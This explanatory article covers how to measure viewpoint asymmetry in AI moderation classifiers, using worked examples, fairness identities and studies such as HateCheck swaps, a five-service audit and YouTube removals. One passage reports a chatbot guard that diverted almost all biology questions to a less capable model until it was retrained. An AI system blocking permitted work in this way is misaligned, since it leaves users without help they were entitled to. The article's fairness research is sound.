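# Measuring viewpoint asymmetry in AI moderation classifiers across political and regional contexts

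## What does a moderation classifier do, and what would it mean for one to favour a side?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a service's own rules, and acting on it. On large services, software does most of this work. A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in text, an image or a video and returns a label or score indicating whether it breaks a content rule, such as a rule against hate speech or praise of terrorism. Social platforms use these models to remove posts, reduce how many people see them and choose which ones a human should review. Chatbot companies use them to screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers.

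Conservatives and progressives in the United States, Palestinians, Israelis and many others have complained that moderation systems treat their side worse. They are alleging viewpoint asymmetry, which means different treatment of speech that is comparable except for the side, group or country it favours or attacks. The allegation is hard to check, partly because real posts from opposing camps seldom differ in just one respect, and partly because the same gap in removals can have several different causes.

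### The path of one post

Suppose a supporter of the Green party posts "Tomorrow we bury the Blues" on a large social platform the night before an election. The parties are invented, but real platforms follow the steps described below.

The platform has a written rule against threats of violence. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on language models for content labelling, describes how policy teams write such rules for frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use their own discretion. The rules are therefore black-and-white, and they grow with every new edge case. Specialists with more discretion handle only a tiny fraction of decisions.

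Annotators, the people who label examples, apply that code to thousands of posts, and engineers train a classifier on the labelled set. In the traditional design, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model is never given the text of the rule and has to infer it from what the violating examples have in common. It therefore learns the annotators' practice. If they marked sporting taunts as threats, the model will tend to do the same, whatever the people who wrote the rule intended. Some newer models take the rule and the post together as input, so a company can change the rule without retraining. They are slower and cost more to run, and OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

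The model then estimates the probability that the post breaks the rule, and the platform acts when

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{post}, \text{rule}) \geq \tau,$$

where τ is the threshold, the score above which a platform acts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the problem up in this way, with engineers tuning τ on a labelled sample until the errors meet some target. The sample input in that paper also includes the account's name, biography, follower count, stated country and recent posts. With inputs like these, two people who write the same sentence can receive different scores.

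Suppose the Green supporter's post scores 0.84 and the threshold for removal is 0.80. The platform still has to turn that score into an action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer, whose decision then becomes training material. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, counts all of these as content moderation, along with cutting off a user's income from posts and suspending the account. Counting only deletions would therefore miss many moderation actions, including demotion, which leaves the post online.

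Here the platform deletes the post. Most of Meta's removals happen automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations* (2023), and the company has been moving towards more advanced AI review since announcing the change in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The account may also receive a strike. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), the first strike brings a warning, the second to the sixth bring limits on features such as posting in groups, the seventh brings a one-day ban on creating content, the eighth a three-day ban, and the tenth onwards a 30-day ban. Breaches of the dangerous organisations policy, which bans support for groups and people Meta lists as terrorist, violent or hateful, can bring extra restrictions from the first strike, such as losing live video.

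Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025) specifies that strikes expire after a year, but small error rates can add up within that time. Someone might write 200 harmless political posts in a year and face a 0.5% chance of wrongful removal on each. If every removal brings a strike and no appeal succeeds, they would collect one strike on average. At a 4% chance, the average would be eight strikes, which is enough for a three-day ban.

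The author can appeal, and if Meta agrees that it made a mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also requires the platform to give reasons for a restriction and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The platform may not settle complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though that body cannot bind the platform.

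### Comment sections and chatbots

News publishers run similar models on readers' comments. Many used Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The service closes at the end of 2026 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

A guard model is a moderation classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Chinese Qwen models, describes one that labels prompts and replies as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. A strict mode treats this content as unsafe and a loose mode treats it as safe, so an operator choosing a mode is doing much the same thing as setting a threshold.

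Such choices can change a product a great deal. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a guard that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company then rewrote the guard's rules, made new training data from them and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A company could change the limits on political questions in the same way.

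A chatbot can also refuse without a guard. Alignment training, which comes after a language model's initial training and teaches it what to say, refuse or flag, puts the rule into the same model that writes the answers. OpenAI, for instance, trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies. These refusals come with no separate score for an outsider to inspect and no threshold for the company to adjust.

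### Counting the errors

The Green supporter used "bury" as a figure of speech, so the platform made a mistake with the post. The table shows the post alongside seven others from the same evening, with invented scores.

| Post | Score | Breaks the rule on threats? | Result at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Burn down the Green office tonight" | 0.96 | Yes | Rightly removed |
| "Any Blue who turns up to vote gets a beating" | 0.91 | Yes | Rightly removed |
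| "Tomorrow we bury the Blues" | 0.84 | No | False positive |
| "Bring petrol to the Green rally, you know why" | 0.62 | Yes | False negative |
| "Police beat my brother at the rally, here is the video" | 0.55 | No | Rightly left up |
| "The Blue tax plan is theft" | 0.21 | No | Rightly left up |
| "Green voters are fools" | 0.17 | No | Rightly left up |
| "Polls close at eight" | 0.01 | No | Rightly left up |

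Four measures summarise a table like this:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of permitted posts that the system wrongly flags: one in five.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of violating posts that it misses: one in three.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule: two in three.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all posts that break the rule: three in eight.

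Over-enforcement is acting on posts that break no rule, and under-enforcement is failing to act on posts that do. Raising the threshold reduces the first but increases the second. At 0.50, the platform catches the petrol post but also deletes the video of the beating. At 0.95, it deletes no harmless posts but leaves two real threats online. No threshold gets all eight posts right, because the model scores a harmless post higher than a dangerous one, and only a better model can fix that.

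Real prevalence is far lower than three in eight. The human coders in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. When nearly everything is harmless, even a very small false positive rate produces many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeated an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision on Facebook at around 91% by the middle of the year, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. These figures cover different periods, but they don't contradict each other, because the 0.1% is a share of everything people posted and the one in eleven is a share of what Meta acted on.

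All these measures except the raw count of flags need what researchers call ground truth, the labels treated as correct when counting a classifier's errors. People produce these labels, and they don't always agree. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff estimate precision by relabelling a sample of posts on which the company has acted, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, and they still make mistakes. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled each post separately and reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good agreement on the fairly broad question of whether a post is safe or unsafe. Political material poses a deeper problem, because if the labels lean towards the Blues, a model that leans the same way will look accurate.

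### Rule, model and enforcement

Suppose Green supporters have more posts removed than Blue supporters. The platform's rule may be the cause. If it bans praise of a Green militia but allows praise of a Blue one, even a classifier that makes no errors will remove more Green posts. Meta's dangerous organisations policy can work this way, since the company's list determines which groups users may not support. An unequal rule may be defensible (perhaps only the Green militia has bombed a market), or it may reflect the preferences of whoever drew up the list. That is a political and moral question, which measuring error rates or retraining the model cannot settle.

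A model asymmetry arises when the rule is even-handed but the classifier errs more on one side. It might flag Green figures of speech as threats while letting equivalent Blue ones pass. It might also miss threats against Greens, which harms the targets of posts rather than their authors. Both failures can affect the same community. *Does AI Understand Arabic?* (Elswah, 2024) argues that Facebook over-moderates some Arabic content while leaving other violating content up, and that this inconsistency limits political debate in the region. Which side a model "favours" therefore depends on both how freely each side can speak and how well the platform protects each from abuse.

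Even when the rule and the model are fair, enforcement can be unequal, most obviously because of staffing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system in which a classifier's scores help to rank the tweets in each language, and moderators review as many as they have time for, starting from the top. For example, if two languages each have a million posts a day and each reviewer can check 400 a day, a hundred reviewers can cover the top 4% of posts in one language, while ten can cover only the top 0.4% in the other. Threats ranked below that 0.4% stay up even though the model ranked them correctly.

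Access to the company can also affect which posts get reviewed. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision from the body that reviews Meta's moderation, concerned an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed those threats only after she complained to employees she knew, which most people who receive threats cannot do.

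Governments also put outside pressure on moderation. When an authority in an EU country orders action against a post, Meta (2025) first checks the post against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. If it doesn't, Meta reviews whether the order is valid and may block the post in that country alone. Meta counted over 27 million restrictions under local law in the second half of 2025, some of them automatic. That total covers only content that did not break Meta's own rules, so a state that keeps reporting one side's posts could get many of them removed under those rules without adding to the total.

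The classifier may also flag one side more often simply because the two sides post different things, without any unfairness. Suppose each party writes 100,000 posts, and the prevalence of violations is 1% among the Blues and 5% among the Greens. For both parties, the classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts. It flags 1,790 Blue posts and 4,950 Green ones, so the Greens have almost three times as many posts flagged. But more than half of the flagged Blue posts broke no rule, compared with fewer than a fifth of the flagged Green ones. Neither difference is evidence of a biased model. The platform may still be favouring a side, because prevalence depends on the rule. If only the Green militia is on the list, Greens will break the rule more often by definition.

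### Language, region, ethnicity and viewpoint

Many disputes about political bias in moderation rest on data about a variable other than political viewpoint, usually language. American conservatives and progressives share a language and a country but differ in their views. Mandarin speakers live in places with very different politics. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwan, treats everyday talk about public figures and relations with China as legitimate civic discussion there, though such talk is politically sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking regions. An author's ethnicity may show in their dialect or name, but it does not determine their opinions.

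In some conflicts, language and political side nearly coincide. Most Palestinians write mainly in Arabic and most Jewish Israelis in Hebrew, so a model that is worse at Arabic than at Hebrew will make more errors on Palestinian posts, even if nothing in its training concerned the conflict. It will also make more errors on Arabic posts unrelated to the conflict, such as those by Moroccan football fans discussing a match.

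The size of the effect depends on how closely language tracks political side. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 4% in one language and 1% in another, and that Greens write 90% of their posts in the first while Blues write 90% of theirs in the second. The Greens' overall false positive rate is then 3.7% and the Blues' 1.3%, even though nothing in the model refers to party. For a Green supporter whose posts keep disappearing, the result is the same as political bias, but the cause is different, and engineers might be able to fix it with better training data in the first language. Comparing Green and Blue posts written in the same language would distinguish the two, because a gap would remain if the model reacted to party but not if language were the only cause.

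## How can asymmetry be measured, and what can each method prove?

Researchers look for asymmetry in five main ways. They compare a classifier's error rates on posts that people have already labelled, swap the names in a text to see whether its score changes, compare how often a platform removes each side's posts, re-label posts that the platform has removed, or collect complaints from users. Some of this work needs a platform's internal records, while a swap test needs only a way to send text to the model. The methods also measure different things, so the same posts and decisions can show equality on one measure and a fivefold gap on another.

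### Error rates on labelled posts

To compare error rates, an auditor needs a sample of posts from each side, the classifier's decision on each post, and a reliable label for whether the post breaks the rule. The auditor then calculates each side's false positive and false negative rates.

In the earlier example, two parties post 100,000 items each. Suppose the share of posts that are violations rises to 2% among the Blues and 8% among the Greens, while the classifier still catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts on both sides. If the platform removes everything flagged, it removes 2.58% of Blue posts and 7.32% of Green posts. The gap again comes entirely from the difference in prevalence.

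Precision, though, is about 62% for the Blues and 87% for the Greens. A manager who looks only at precision might decide that the platform is being too cautious with the Greens and lower the threshold for their posts. Engineers could produce the same result without thinking about politics, by setting a separate threshold for each language to reach the same precision in all of them. Suppose the lower threshold raises the catch rate among the Greens to 95% and their false positive rate to 5%.

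| | Blues | Greens, same threshold | Greens, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Violations removed | 1,600 | 6,400 | 7,600 |
| Permitted posts removed | 980 | 920 | 4,600 |
| Removal rate | 2.58% | 7.32% | 12.2% |
| Precision | 62% | 87% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Precision is now about 62% for both parties, so the manager can truthfully report that a removed post is equally likely to have deserved removal whichever party its author supports. But permitted posts by Greens are now removed at five times the rate of permitted posts by Blues.

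An identity links these quantities:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is prevalence, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of violations that the classifier catches. The identity follows from counting posts. Out of N posts, the classifier catches TPR × p × N violations. For each violation it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV permitted posts on average. Dividing the total wrongly flagged posts by the (1 − p) × N permitted posts gives the false positive rate.

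The fraction p/(1 − p) is about 0.020 for the Blues and 0.087 for the Greens, so the Greens' fraction is 4.3 times as large. If both sides had the same precision and catch rate, the Greens' false positive rate would also be 4.3 times the Blues'. In the table, their rate is five times as high, mainly because the lower threshold also catches more Green violations.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. The company that makes COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. In the Florida data at issue, 51% of Black defendants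 and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When prevalence differs between groups, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates unless it produces no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about scores, before anyone has chosen a threshold. In moderation terms, their three conditions are as follows:

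- Scores are calibrated on each side, so that 70% of the Blue posts scored 0.7 break the rule, and 70% of the Green ones do too.
- Violating posts have the same average score on both sides.
- Permitted posts have the same average score on both sides.

All three conditions can hold together only if both sides have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly. If a side's scores are calibrated, their average equals its prevalence, p. That average also combines the average score of its violating posts, x, with the average score of its permitted posts, y, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same for both sides, p must be the same too. The only exception is a model with x = 1 and y = 0, which makes no mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

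When two political sides break a rule at different rates, a critic can nearly always find a measure on which the classifier looks unfair, and the company can often find one on which it looks fair. The choice of measure isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the complaint. If people complain that the platform keeps deleting their side's harmless posts, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, and showing equal precision doesn't address their complaint. If they complain that threats against their side stay up, the relevant measure is the false negative rate. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be the best choice, because the alternatives can have serious drawbacks. Giving COMPAS equal precision and equal false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

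### An audit of five moderation services

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, define speech suppression as the false positive rate for texts related to a group divided by the rate for the whole dataset. A value of 1 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group as often as texts in general, and 2 means twice as often. For services that return only scores, they divide the median score of permitted texts about the group by the median for all permitted texts. The measure leaves out violating texts, so a group that attracts a lot of real abuse does not look over-enforced for that reason alone. This also means that the measure cannot show how much abuse a service misses.

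The team tested Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the guard model Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used about 544,000 comments, tweets and other short texts, and about 24,000 texts, mostly synopses of films and television episodes, from datasets related to generative AI. They tagged texts as relating to one or more of nine groups: women, men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability.

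The synopses had no moderation labels, so the researchers used age ratings, treating a synopsis as permitted if the film or episode was rated as suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. This is a clever way to get labels with little effort from people who have no stake in the audit. A film suitable for teenagers is very unlikely to have a synopsis that needs removing, but an adult rating doesn't show that a synopsis should be removed, because a film for adults may well have a harmless one.

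The table gives the group with the highest value for each service.

| Service | Short texts | Synopses and other AI-related texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google Cloud | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the figures for Perspective and Google compare median scores, while the others compare false positive rates. A ratio can also be high because the rate in the second column is low. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted texts in that column, so its ratio of 5.05 means it wrongly flagged around 15% of the permitted texts about men. Claude's rate for texts about men was about 25%. The models tested are older than the ones companies use now.

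Men and white people probably appear in the table because texts about different groups also differ in other ways. Among the wrongly flagged texts in the second column, violence was the most common theme for most services, and films tagged as being about men may contain more shootings. Proebsting and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the over-flagging to identity alone. Google's figures have another problem, because its service returns scores for topics such as religion, politics and health, and the audit takes each text's highest score in any category. A harmless synopsis about a synagogue could score highly because the service correctly classified it as being about religion.

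None of the nine groups is a political party, but many of the mistakes the audit found involved politics. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged short texts from each of the three services that return a yes or no. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's. They did not record which side each text favoured. The counts also don't show how much political content raises the risk of a mistake, because we don't know how much of the whole dataset was political.

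### Swap tests

A swap test scores two texts that differ only in the group, party or country named. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a toxicity model that put the probability of toxicity at 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight". They call a classifier fair with respect to a set of swaps if

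$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \epsilon$$

for every text x and every swapped version x′, where f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. They summarise the results by averaging the gap over all the swaps.

This design deals with some of the problems in the audit of five services. Only the name changes, so the name must have caused the difference in score. The auditor doesn't need to know whether either text breaks the rule, only that both deserve the same answer.

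Political swap tests can go wrong when that last assumption fails. "Democrats are evil" and "Republicans are evil" may well be equivalent, since each insults supporters of a large American party and it is hard to think of a neutral rule that would permit only one. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a pair that isn't equivalent, because only the first uses a common insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing a model to score them equally can harm the more vulnerable group.

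Swapping an occupier and an occupied people may fail for a similar reason. If the Northern army occupies a valley where Southerners live, "Northerners must get out of the valley" could be a demand for the army to withdraw, while "Southerners must get out of the valley" is a call to expel the inhabitants. A classifier may be right to score the second sentence higher. In real conflicts the two sides often disagree about who is occupying whom, so an auditor takes a position by deciding whether a pair is equivalent. Swapping the names of two militias is also a problem if only one is on the platform's list of dangerous organisations, because the platform's rule then requires different answers.

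Garg and colleagues deal with this by concentrating on texts that people have judged non-toxic. They expect fewer asymmetric pairs there, since stereotypes and attacks on vulnerable groups mostly appear in toxic comments. They also test artificial sentences in which the context settles whether the text is toxic, whatever name appears in it. A political version might start from uncontroversial statements like "I voted for the Greens". Such a test provides little evidence about how classifiers treat insults and threats, which cause many of the disputes.

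A classifier can also pass a swap test and still treat one side worse. Suppose Greens write mostly about policing and Blues mostly about tax, and the classifier often mistakes descriptions of police violence for threats. Swapping the party names would not change the results, because the error comes from the topic, but Greens would still lose more permitted posts. A classifier may also pass because the company trained it on sentences like the ones in the test. OpenAI trained its moderation endpoint on such sentences. On a dataset made from similar templates, Proebsting and colleagues measured speech suppression of 0.1 for non-Christian groups, compared with 2.19 for the same groups across all the short texts.

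### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used swaps to test hate speech classifiers for measurement invariance, a term from psychological testing which means that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way for every group. A maths exam full of wordy questions lacks this property because it also tests the reading skills of pupils who are still learning the language.

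The researchers used HateCheck, a published set of short English texts labelled hateful or non-hateful. It contains 421 sentence templates (325 hateful, 96 non-hateful) that each have seven versions, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers asked four general language models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) to label each text and briefly give a reason. To measure the effect of naming a group, they compared the model's errors on that group's version of each template with its average error on the other six versions, then averaged the differences over all the templates.

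All four models scored well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) between 95.3% and 96.6%. But Hy4's false negative rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hate against women than for hate against the other groups in otherwise identical sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 11.2. DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher and GLM's was 1.6 points higher, while MiniMax showed no clear gap. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

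The models often gave different reasons for the same statement depending on which group it targeted. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed only or mainly the version about women, it described that version as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while citing protected status for at least one of the others. It excused some hostility to immigrants as political commentary, including a claim that allowing more of them into government would ruin the country. This last result comes closest to a political asymmetry, because left and right often disagree about where opposition to immigration becomes hatred of immigrants.

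A model's stated reason may not describe the process that produced its label, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria the models gave. Their prompt experiment, which added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, provides stronger evidence. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. With it, the gap for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a change too large to attribute to chance.

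False positives gave a different result, because the raw figures mostly compared different sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. But HateCheck has 132 templates that exist only for some groups, and 81 of those involve reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives on texts about Black people were of this kind. Keeping only the templates shared by all seven groups reduced the excess to 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. The gaps in false negatives remained because they had arisen within the shared templates, where only the target differed.

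The result shows that merely naming Black people was not the main trigger for the false positives, which can still do harm. Fixing the wording takes reclaimed slurs out of the comparison, but people still use them, and a classifier that flags them will disproportionately remove harmless posts by Black and gay users. Political speech has equivalents, such as slogans that only one side uses. A swap test has to leave these out because they have no counterpart on the other side, although posts containing them may be the ones that are repeatedly removed from the side that uses them.

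### Removal rates on a real platform

Swap tests and labelled datasets examine a model in isolation. To find out what happens on a platform, researchers can record which posts disappear and compare the rates across political sides. They need to observe the posts before removal and know each one's political leaning.

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, distinguish two standards. Independence requires the chance of removal to be the same for left and right. Separation requires it to be the same only among posts that match on everything that could justify removal, such as hate speech. A shared threshold removes 7.32% of the Greens' posts and 2.58% of the Blues', so it fails independence, but it meets separation. Cutting the Greens' removal rate to 2.58% would achieve independence but leave up at least 5,420 of their 8,000 violating posts,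 even if the platform never removed a harmless one.

The researchers applied both standards to YouTube, using data from their earlier paper, *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019). They had taken 84,068 comments that were online on 258 political videos in January 2018 and found that about 3.2% of the comments had disappeared by June. They classed each video as left- or right-leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared its publisher's website more.

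Comments under right-leaning videos were significantly more likely to disappear, so disappearance was not independent of political leaning. But those comments also contained more swear words, and the videos had attracted more dislikes. The researchers therefore estimated a propensity score for each comment, the probability that its video leaned right given the comment's vocabulary and the video's views, likes, dislikes, extremeness and accuracy. When they matched comments with similar scores, they found no significant difference in how likely comments were to disappear under left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

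This is much better than comparing raw totals, but the evidence has gaps. Nobody outside YouTube knew whether a classifier, a human moderator, the video's owner or the commenter had removed each comment. The study also recorded the politics of the video rather than of the comment, and a comment under a conservative video may come from a progressive who objects to it.

The result also depends on which variables are matched. If opponents dislike a video and report the comments under it, and YouTube acts on the reports, then matching on dislikes hides one way moderation could favour a side. Matching on fact-checkers' verdicts has the same problem if those verdicts lean one way. The researchers simulated biased fact-checkers and found that a slight bias left the result unchanged, while more extreme assumptions could produce apparent bias against either side. On this evidence, the higher removal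 rate for the right did not amount to bias by YouTube, but the study does not show that the platform treated both sides equally.

Removal rates alone cannot show what the right rate would have been. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's handling of Arabic and Hebrew posts from May 2021, said there is no ground truth for enforcement rates.

### Re-labelling removed posts

A platform can supply part of that ground truth by re-labelling a random sample of removed posts, as Meta does to estimate precision. Outsiders can rarely do this because they cannot see the removed posts.

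Re-labelling is good at finding careless enforcement. If 40% of the posts removed from one side turn out to be harmless, the platform has a problem to fix. But re-labelling is much worse at finding asymmetry, as the table of Greens and Blues shows. An auditor would find about 62% precision for both sides even when Greens were losing permitted posts five times as often as Blues. The auditor would also suspect unfairness to the Blues (62% against 87%) when the two sides' error rates were identical. To get from precision to false positive rates, the auditor also needs a random sample of the posts that stayed up, from which to estimate prevalence and the number of violations the platform missed.

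If the people who re-judge a sample of posts apply the same guidelines with the same training as the original reviewers, they will repeat any mistake that those guidelines encourage. The sample can then reveal departures from the platform's usual practice, but not a slant in the practice itself.

### User complaints

Complaints require no special access, and they can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. One documented case proves that a kind of mistake happens, but it cannot show how often, or whether the mistake also affects the other side.

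The US Federal Trade Commission invited submissions from people who believed that platforms had censored them. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* predicted that the agency would receive hundreds or thousands of anecdotes, many anonymous, that staff would probably be unable to verify. Even accurate complaints would be hard to interpret. At the shared threshold in the example, the platform wrongly removes 980 Blue posts and 920 Green ones. If one in ten Blue authors and one in fifty Green authors complain, a regulator receives 98 complaints from Blues and about 18 from Greens. The difference reflects who knows about the form, who expects a reply and who has been urged by their politicians to complain.

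People may also misjudge why a post disappeared, and Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that users tend to overestimate bias in moderation. Other failures may never lead to a complaint, because an author may not know that a platform has demoted a post, and the target of a threat may never see it. Auditors can best use complaints to choose which phrases and topics to test by other methods.

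### Sample size and threshold

Most posts break no rule, so small samples contain very few of the cases an audit needs. An auditor who checks 1,000 permitted Blue posts and finds ten false positives can conclude only that the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The auditor would need roughly 7,700 permitted posts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 1.5%. False negatives are even harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 Blue posts contains only about 20 violations. If the classifier catches 16 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

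Large datasets can support less certainty than their size suggests if the items are not independent. Wang and Song calculated their intervals by resampling whole templates, since the seven versions of one sentence are not independent evidence. The YouTube study had 84,068 comments, but they came from 258 videos by 91 channels, and all the political variation was between videos. Testing many groups also produces some gaps by chance. Four models, seven groups and two kinds of error make 56 comparisons, and about three of them would fall outside a 95% interval even if no real difference existed. Chance could explain GLM's remaining excess for Black people, whose interval starts at 0.2, but the 8.3-point gap for women is far too large to dismiss that way.

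The choice of threshold can create or hide a gap even when the model stays the same. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gave the open toxicity model toxic-bert two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The model scored the sentence 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. At a threshold of 0.70, it flags only the sentence about the Muslim man. At 0.60 it flags both and at 0.95 it flags neither, so an auditor who saw only the flags at either of those thresholds would find no difference.

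Comparing groups over the whole range of thresholds is therefore safer. Ghimire did this with 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and the model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes. He called this a gap in false positive rates, but he had assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in toxicity. A valid comparison of false positives would need people to label the tweets first.

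### When the labels themselves are in dispute

People who label political posts may disagree along political lines, a problem that *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) addresses. If one side supplies most of the labels, an audit can miss a large asymmetry. Suppose that mostly Blue annotators wrongly mark 2,300 of the 92,000 permitted Green posts as violations. A classifier trained on similar labels flags 80% of those posts and 1% of the remaining 89,700. Its false positive rate is 1% when measured against the annotators' labels, the same as for the Blues, but about 3% when measured against the correct labels.

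Researchers in the COMPAS dispute wanted to know whether a defendant committed another crime, but they could observe only the reoffenders whom the police caught. Chouldechova points out that American police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures at the time. If they caught offenders from one group more often, a fairness audit could be misleading. Auditors of moderation face the same risk when they treat a platform's past removals or its users' reports as the correct answers.

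Sometimes an apparent error reflects a difference in definition. All four models in Wang and Song's study misclassified the same 26 HateCheck texts, when about three shared errors would be expected by chance. Nearly all of these texts were abuse of individuals or of non-protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful because it defines hate as abuse that targets a protected group, while the models applied a broader definition.

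Averaging the labels of people who disagree hides their disagreement. An auditor can instead calculate the error rates twice, once with labels from Green annotators and once with labels from Blue ones. If the Greens' false positive rate is higher both times, the finding does not depend on which side's labels are used. If it is higher only with Green labels, the two sides disagree about what the rule forbids, which a larger sample will not resolve.

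## Do classifiers treat left-wing and right-wing speech differently?

People who say that moderation favours the left may mean that classifiers let users insult conservatives more freely than progressives, or that platforms remove more of conservatives' posts and accounts. An outsider can check the first claim with a swap test, which sends a classifier the same insult about each side. The second claim depends on what real users wrote and what a platform then did, which is much harder to observe.

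### Insults aimed at each side

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) ran a swap test on the moderation system OpenAI was using in January 2023. He combined 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour with 19 sentence templates, which gave 6,764 derogatory sentences about each group he tested. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that promotes economic choice and individual responsibility, published the results.

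On average, the system gave insults to Democrats higher hate scores than the same insults to Republicans. Rozado also ranked 78 group names by the average hate score for insults to each group. "Disabled people", "Blacks" and "gay people" ranked highest, while "Republican voters", "Republicans" and "wealthy people" ranked lowest. The left-wing label ranked higher in all six matched pairs of political labels on the list.

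| Left-wing label | Rank | Right-wing label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

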